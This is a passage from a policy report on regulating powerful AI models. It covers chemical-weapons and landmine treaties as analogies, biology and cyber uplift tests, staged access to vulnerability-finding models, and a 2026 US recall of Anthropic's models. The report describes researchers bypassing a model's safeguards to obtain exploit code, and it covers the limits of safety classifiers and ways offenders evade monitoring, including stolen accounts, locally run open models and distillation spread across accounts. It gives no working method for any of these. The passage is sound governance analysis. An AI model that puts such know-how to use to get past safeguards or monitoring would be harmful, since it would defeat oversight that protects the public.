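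Britain has started to argue about the same gap. The government relies mostly on existing regulators, and a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, has described AI systems as "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) proposes keeping this arrangement and adding binding safety requirements for the most powerful models, including tests before release. Most leading developers voluntarily promised much of this in Seoul in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and advises on them, but it cannot compel a company to take part or to fix the problems the institute finds.

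Ritchie compares this to traffic law, which tells people how to drive and also requires cars to have seatbelts. A rule on models could even reduce the total burden. If the law requires resistance to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), a regulator can ask a handful of developers once or thousands of deployers separately, and most deployers lack both the expertise and the access to do anything about it. This argument applies to properties that every copy of a model shares, but not to a bank's lending decisions, which depend on the bank's own data and customers.

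The proposal might make developers less open with the Institute if they fear that a regulator will use their disclosures against them. Ritchie would therefore keep the two bodies separate and limit what they share, as Britain does in finance. A harder problem is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. If a foreign model helped somebody start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain even if Britain had banned the model. Ritchie accepts this but replies that many harms are local, and that a British regulator could, for example, keep out a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children. Ritchie also expects a regulator to give Britain more bargaining power, but this is less certain, because a developer might withhold its model from a market of Britain's size.

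## Deciding what to do when the same capability helps and harms

Some capabilities are "dual use", meaning they help honest users and criminals alike. A program that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair them or help a thief exploit them. A rule on the system would take the program away from both, while a rule on its use might not apply until the thief had broken in. States had to deal with dual use in chemistry long before AI.

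### Weapons defined by purpose

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and industry now uses all three to make ordinary products. Banning the chemicals themselves would have shut down much of the chemical industry. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war, so states could keep stockpiling them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned chemical weapons altogether but defined them largely by purpose.

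Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but an army may not use it against enemy soldiers.

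The definition also covers chemicals that the Convention did not list in 1993. In 2018 an attacker smeared a Novichok nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England. The agent was still unlisted, but it was a chemical weapon because its use served no permitted purpose. States added the Novichok agents to the lists a year later.

How much of a material someone holds is evidence of what they intend to do with it. A defence laboratory can explain a few grams of sarin as material for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes.

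The lists, called Schedules, identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check. Sarin is on the strictest list because it has almost no use outside war. Phosgene is on the loosest, and chlorine is on none, though using it as a weapon is still forbidden. A plant can count as a weapons facility if it makes a chemical from the strictest list, or an unlisted one that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The definition exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne, and plants open to inspection where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of output.

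A drafter can learn from this combination because the broad definition stops people from escaping the ban by inventing a new substance, and companies can see from the lists what to report without guessing anyone's intentions. The criterion would also exempt a flaw-finding system whose owner only repairs what it finds, whereas Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponisation would not.

### What is a quantity of software?

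Limits on how much a person may hold make no sense for software, because someone with a hundred copies of a model is hardly more dangerous than someone with one, and anyone with one copy can make the rest in an afternoon.

A regulator could instead measure how much work a model does and for how many people. A hospital that runs a flaw-finding model against its own 300 servers is using it in a quantity that fits its purpose, unlike an account that runs the same model against 300,000 servers belonging to strangers. This approach resembles the Convention's tonne-per-year rule more than a limit on stocks, and someone would have to keep records of what the model does.

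"Types" could mean abilities. A clinic's appointment system doesn't need the ability to explain how viruses evade vaccines. But a general-purpose model comes with all its abilities at once, so a firm that buys one to write letters also gets its ability to advise on chemistry. If the criterion were applied literally, almost every customer would possess an unsuitable type. A developer can limit what each customer may do with a model on its own servers, but not with one whose weights it has published. The criterion therefore works better as a rule on access than on possession.

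### Which technologies can states control?

Whether such a rule can work between rival states is a separate question. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, uses two scales to try to explain why states have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It is high if the two look different, develop along different paths and operate in different places, and if converting one to the other takes a long time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty.

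| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties | Warships: treaties, checked from a distance |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", because states there need inspections that they cannot afford to allow.

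A technology can move between the boxes. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Space technology moved in the opposite direction, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in 1978, the Soviets asked to add the civilian Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons.

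Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies over 29 periods, and by their own scoring 23 of the periods strongly support it. Some of these are weak tests of the theory. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, but they record no attempt to negotiate one. Chemicals are a harder test because military and civilian ones are difficult to tell apart and the civilian industry is enormous, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They attribute this to armies using chemical weapons for only a few missions, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Chemical companies still pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

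### AI on the two scales

Military and civilian AI models are hard to distinguish. The parameter file of a model that finds tanks looks like that of a model that sorts parcels, developers train both models in similar ways, and both can run in the same data centre. Converting a model from one use to the other may take a few hours of further training or just a different instruction.

AI is already highly integrated into society, and increasingly so. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) compare AI to electricity in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* and point out that hundreds of millions of users now depend on commercial models. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two best models. The company could not separate foreign users from the rest fast enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

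Vaynman and Volpe therefore place military AI in the dead zone and suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, an approach this report calls use rules. They acknowledge the drawback that states can respond only after the damage is done.

Their forecast is less secure than their history because it extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, yet they describe AI as roughly that kind of technology. The theory also concerns inspections between rivals, whereas a British inspector who visits a British laboratory does not give its secrets to an enemy. Banks and drug makers already accept inspections. The dead zone is therefore an argument against expecting a treaty on AI capabilities, but a much weaker one against a national law.

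Not every model belongs in that category. A model trained only on viral genomes has few uses and few owners. Like a uranium enrichment plant, it is hard to judge from outside but isolated enough to inspect.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

How much restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm AI makes possible. In biology, the most direct evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly assign untrained people to work with or without AI.

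In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

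The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect from the models of that time, but there may have been a modest one.

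A second trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, these novices beat experts who worked without AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

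The most likely reason for the difference is that the second trial required no laboratory work. In a laboratory, someone can get a correct answer from a model and still contaminate the sample. This is somewhat reassuring, but better instructions might prevent some of those mistakes. Both trials used models that are now well behind the best, and neither recruited people who had years to practise and were determined to cause harm. A regulator should therefore not treat the 2025 laboratory result as proof that a model released in 2026 is safe.

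### A simulated company network

Computer security has no laboratory bottleneck, because the whole task happens on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, the model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

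Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder range, whose network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

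The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The result therefore shows what the models can do, which is the evidence needed for a system rule based on capability, but it doesn't show what a customer could get the public version to do.

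Other tests suggest there are still limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, for example, attack hardened targets in novel ways when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

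None of these tests measured how much the same models help defenders. A company that ran GPT-6.2 Astra against its own network would get a list of weaknesses to fix. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders can act on what it finds.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders access first. On 7 April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public. This is staged access, in which a developer releases a model to trusted users before others. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco could search their own products for flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and recorded many of the flaws it found in a public ledger.

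The security firm VulnCheck has followed that ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out its November count:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Found in total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| of which duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| of which not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
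| of which marked fixed | 217 |

Of the 5,083 flaws in the last two rows, 4% were marked fixed. Progress had also slowed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November.

The ledger understates how fast flaws are being repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix. That is about 21 a week since the launch, not counting any repairs the partners made to their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its products.

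Suppose that defenders know of 4,866 flaws on the day they get a model, and that attackers get an equally good one *L* weeks later. If defenders fix *r* flaws a week, 4,866 − *rL* flaws are still unfixed when attackers get their model.

| Fixes per week | Open after a 4-week lead | Open after a 26-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (recent pace in the ledger) | 4,858 | 4,814 |
| 21 (average on the dashboard) | 4,782 | 4,320 |
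| 190 | 4,106 | 0 |

An extra five months achieves little at either of the actual speeds, but closes every remaining flaw at 190 fixes a week. The effects of a longer head start and faster repairs multiply each other, so a government that pays for one and neglects the other will waste much of its money. If attackers get the model first, *L* is zero or less, and the defenders start with every flaw open.

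The calculation doesn't account for the many reports that are wrong or trivial. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Attackers also don't use most real flaws. VulnCheck knew of only two in use among 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The calculation also leaves out that a published fix protects nobody until users install it, and that it can show an attacker where to look.

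Attackers also have to find the same flaws, but this is becoming more likely. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in those eight weeks, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI makes rediscovery more likely. A shorter deadline puts pressure on a company with a security team, but a volunteer who already has 45 reports to read may miss it, and publishing the flaw then helps attackers.

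Checking possible flaws and fixing them are both limited by how many people can do the work. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws with its open-source scanner and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It sent almost 5,000 more reports unchecked to maintainers who had asked for all of them. A legislator who wants defenders to benefit from staged access should therefore ask who will check the reports and write the fixes. Paying maintainers, or requiring each report to include a tested repair, might do more good than adding another hundred organisations to the access list.

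### Between a ban and free release

Staged access is one form of vetted access, in which a developer checks users' identities before letting them use a dangerous ability. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access. These tiers are the closest thing in AI to matching types and quantities to a purpose. Their weakness is that the developer decides who counts as a defender. A large bank will pass the checks easily, but a student who maintains a program that much of the internet depends on may not. Criminals can also steal the account of someone who has passed.

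Safeguards such as training a model to refuse apply to everybody and do not require anyone to prove who they are. But they have trouble with requests that look the same from an attacker and a defender, like the phishing email and the ordinary payment reminder. They also don't always work. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Safeguards work better when combined with vetting, because the public version of a model can then refuse many requests while vetted people who need the answers can still get them.

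Delay harms honest users less than a permanent ban, but its value depends on what competitors do. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In 2025 AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the leaders in computer security. That gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. A company that acts alone may delay access to the capability by only a few weeks, but a rule that binds every leading developer in a country could delay it longer.

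Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model itself, so nobody can undo it by deleting a filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the text they used to train models. The models did as well as other models on unrelated tasks, and they resisted extensive further training on the missing subject. But they could still use the information if a user put it in the prompt, so an agent that can search scientific papers might recover some of what its developer left out.

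This method suits biology better than hacking. The most dangerous biological knowledge fills a fairly small part of the scientific literature, and most customers would not notice if it were missing. The Decoder reports that the institute regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. There is no separate body of hacking text to remove, and a model that could not recognise a security flaw would be worse at writing secure software. For hacking, that leaves legislators mainly with vetting, safeguards and the time a delay provides.

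### Harm compared with what?

All these options have drawbacks, so it matters how much harm they prevent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a library book explains how to commit a crime as well as a chatbot does, restricting the chatbot prevents little harm. Measuring marginal risk is a useful corrective because people who demonstrate that a model can give an alarming answer seldom check whether a search engine gives it too.

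The dispute is over what counts as an existing tool. Both biology trials compared AI with the internet alone, which is the right baseline for measuring what AI has changed. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model may prefer to compare it with models already on sale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reasoning is hard to fault for a single release, because a criminal refused by one company can go to the other.

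Comparing each new model only with the last one lets risk build up over many releases to a level nobody chose. Suppose that a group of amateurs has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack with the internet alone, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth of its previous value. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the chance is 2% × 1.1^10, or 5.2%, more than two and a half times where it started.

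Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal this growth. But it would also attribute to the tenth developer risks that the first nine created, even though keeping the tenth model off the market would remove only the risk it added. A regulator considering one company's release therefore needs to know how much risk that release adds. A legislature needs to know the total risk when deciding whether to regulate all such models or to spend more on vaccines and software repairs.

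A developer should measure its model's harms and benefits against the same baseline. If it argues that the model adds little danger because criminals already have similar ones, it cannot fairly take credit for every security flaw the model finds, since defenders could have found many of them with those same rival models.

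## Checking whether the rule can be enforced

A rule aimed at a serious harm still achieves nothing if nobody can apply it. A drafter can check for this in advance by asking four questions:

1. How many parties have to obey? A regulator can inspect five companies but not five million users.
2. Can anyone see a breach? Somebody other than the offender has to be able to tell that it happened, preferably without knowing what the offender intended.
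3. Can the authorities find the wrongdoer and reach them? A gang with stolen accounts in a country that doesn't extradite may be out of reach.
4. Can anyone take the thing back? If a dangerous product is already in use, the rule may need to remove it as well as stop new sales.

The first question is how many parties the regulator must watch, because a small number makes the other questions easier. A regulator watching five companies can examine each one closely and knows where to find them.

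Rules on training large models do well on the first two questions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, most of which would cover models above some compute threshold. This approach is attractive partly because computing power comes from a concentrated supply chain and is, in a phrase the paper quotes, "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can find a data centre and count its chips, and a supplier can refuse to sell it more. These advantages disappear once training ends, because the finished model is a file that fits on a few hard drives.

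### What happened with landmines

States have tried both kinds of rule on anti-personnel landmines, which explode when somebody steps on or near them and can stay live for decades after a war. They began with a use rule, Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which prohibited armies from directing mines at civilians. In a town away from the fighting, armies could lay mines by hand only at an enemy military objective or with measures to protect civilians, such as fences, sentries or warning signs. They also had to record the location of minefields they planned in advance.

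By the mid-1990s the ICRC and a coalition of campaigners had concluded that this rule had failed. The ICRC estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. The protocol did not cover civil wars, in which soldiers and rebels were laying many of the mines, and few states had joined it. An army that did not plan its minefields in advance had to record little, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The rule depended on thousands of commanders obeying it, and a villager who found a mine could not tell whether the soldier who laid it had done so.

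States tightened the protocol in 1996, extending it to civil wars and requiring many mines to disarm themselves. Campaigners thought this left too many exceptions, and the next year a group of states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. This is a system rule, so a crate of mines that an inspector finds in a member's depot is a breach unless the army kept them for training.

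More than 160 states joined the treaty and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. The treaty doesn't account for the whole drop, because some wars also ended in those years. Clearance under the treaty also gave people land they could use again. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that teams cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines.

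Casualties have since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, or about 19 a day, the most since 2020. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists Myanmar and Syria as the main causes. Neither country has joined the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China haven't either.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

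The withdrawals show that a ban lasts only as long as its members feel they can do without the weapon. The five governments gave up mines when they felt safe and changed their minds after a neighbour outside the treaty started a large war. A government that had joined a treaty against some type of AI model would feel the same pressure to leave if it believed a rival outside the treaty was pulling ahead. But the mine ban did make the change visible, because the five governments had to announce their departure months ahead. Commanders who ignored Protocol II gave no such notice.

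### Binding somebody the offender needs

Many AI harms resemble the landmine problem of 1980 in that the possible offenders are numerous and hard to watch. In such cases, the law can instead regulate someone whose help the offenders need. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined this strategy, which he called gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a company from selling shares to the public by refusing to sign false accounts.

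A penalty deters someone who weighs the odds only if it exceeds *g/p*, where *g* is the gain from the crime and *p* is the chance of being caught. If a fraud brings in $5,000 and the police catch one offender in a thousand, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $5 million. Few swindlers could pay such a fine, and no court would impose an equivalent prison sentence for a $5,000 fraud. If the offenders are beyond the reach of the police, *p* is close to zero and no penalty is large enough.

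Kraakman argues that the law should bind gatekeepers only when four conditions are met. Penalties that the state can realistically impose must have failed to deter serious misconduct, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to stop it reliably, even if offenders look for another supplier. Finally, the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

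These conditions are hard to meet. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that this liability supplements direct penalties and is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to show. One drawback is that a gatekeeper that pays for every offender it lets through, but pays nothing for turning away honest customers, will turn away too many of them.

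AI has several candidates for the role.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can withhold | How offenders get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Requests and answers | An answer, an account or the whole model | Use an open-weight model or somebody else's account |
| Cloud provider | Who rents chips, and how many | Computing power | Rent abroad, or run a smaller model at home |
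| App store | The app and how its maker describes it | Distribution to phones | Offer the same service on a website |

Developers of hosted models come closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions. There are few of them, they see what customers ask, and they can refuse one request without cutting off the customer. They fall short because offenders can go elsewhere.

Cloud providers see less. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to make them check customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules. This is easier for training, which a few large customers do in long runs, than for everyday use, which reaches the provider as many short automated requests. Checking each request would also intrude much further on users' privacy. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari rated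 none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

App stores can remove a nudification app from most phones in a day, but they may not want to. Apple once let developers trick children into buying things through their parents' accounts, took a share of the sales, and changed its practice only after the US Federal Trade Commission stepped in. A company that profits from misconduct has little reason of its own to prevent it, so a legal duty adds more than it would for a company that already tries to prevent it.

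### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government tested how much control a developer has over a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

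Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

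At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The company now needed a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

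The two sides described the danger very differently, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the bypass narrow. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that a recall on such grounds would stop nearly all releases if applied to every developer.

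Customers suffered at once. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

The government eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

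Anthropic has since trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to tell it quickly about serious bypasses.

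The case shows that a government can recall a hosted model. The government sent a letter to one company, and within hours users worldwide had lost access, which anyone with an account could confirm. The recall was also reversible, so if it was a mistake, it lasted 18 days. Anthropic had to improve the safeguard only once, on its own servers, for every user to have the new version.

But a recall can single out certain users only if the company can identify them. Lutnick wanted to stop foreigners from using the model, but he also cut off every American customer because Anthropic had not been checking nationality. A legislator who wants to restrict a model for only some people must require identity checks before an emergency and accept the loss of privacy and convenience.

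### The legal objections

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. The department has often used these letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.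 Rozenshtein thinks the law fits a model's parameters best, since they are the technology itself. But the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees and none of its customers.

The government could reply that a user who receives enough answers can reconstruct much of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* uses an analogy with ordinary software to doubt that this argument would succeed. An engineer can laboriously recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology because they contain information needed to build controlled items. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular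 answers.

The letter also applied more broadly than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to a Canadian programmer working on legal software. The procedure also drew criticism. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one.

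No judge has ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair process based on technical facts. A court may reject a recall power based on export law, so drafters who want hosted models to be recallable should write that power into a statute, with a stated standard of danger and a way to appeal.

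### Models that nobody can recall

The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the order, although Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. They also report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In 2026, these models accounted for about 61% of use among the top models there.

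The American government could not send a letter to withdraw GLM-5.2 from the people who have downloaded it, and it has no authority over Z.ai. A rule that covers only hosted models, or only one country's developers, will therefore work for only a limited time.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability and an open model matches it *g* months later. If a rule keeps the closed model from the public for *d* months, criminals have to wait for the shorter of *d* and *g*. Even a permanent ban on the closed model delays them by only *g* months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that *g* was six to ten months for computer security, and the gap has since narrowed, so a rule on closed models alone now delays criminals by perhaps half a year, and possibly less. That delay may be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

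*g* may already have been zero for the ability that worried officials in June. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration attack, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If those tests were right, the order did not keep that ability from a determined attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on the open model. A regulator should run such a comparison before issuing a recall, because it takes only days and can show that the recall would be pointless.

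Developers of open-weight models can build in safeguards, but most of these safeguards do not survive alteration. Ansari concludes that further training removes safeguards inside a model, such as trained refusals, while controls outside it, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, can persist. Users can avoid those outside controls by running the model on their own computers. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up much better, as O'Brien and colleagues found for biology, although a user can still supply the missing information. A law that requires "safeguards" in open models should therefore say how much tampering they must withstand.

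Rivals can also copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, in which a company sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. Distillation is hard to spot because a company that wants a million answers in a month can spread its questions over 10,000 accounts, each of which then sends about three a day, as an ordinary customer might. Developers can look for accounts that share payment details or send suspiciously similar questions, but rivals can still learn from a model as long as the rule allows the public to use it. Distillation therefore tends to shorten *g*, and with it the time that a rule on closed models can gain.

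### Catching people who misuse a model

A use rule leaves the model available and depends on somebody noticing misuse. The developer of a hosted model is best placed to notice it. Anthropic trains Fable to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers on conversations as they happen, and later searches for patterns of misuse. It also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate, a condition it says has hurt its standing with customers.

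Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 990 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones. A company may accept that ratio, because a blocked customer can rephrase the question or use a weaker model, but police could not investigate 500,000 false alarms a day to find 990 real cases. A law that requires providers to report misuse should therefore cover only cases that a person has reviewed or patterns across many requests.

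Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so most successful bypasses unlock only material within that margin. The company says this is true of the bypass that Amazon found. It also says that no developer can prevent bypasses completely. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses, based on how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A legislator could use such a scale to define how severe a bypass must be before a company has to act, which the Commerce Department's letter did not specify.

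Attackers can avoid the developer's oversight by running an open model on their own computers, where no host can watch them. They can also buy access to somebody else's account on a hosted model, so that the host sees a customer who has already passed its checks. Defences outside the model, such as the email filters that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, still work in both cases.

### What the European AI Office can do

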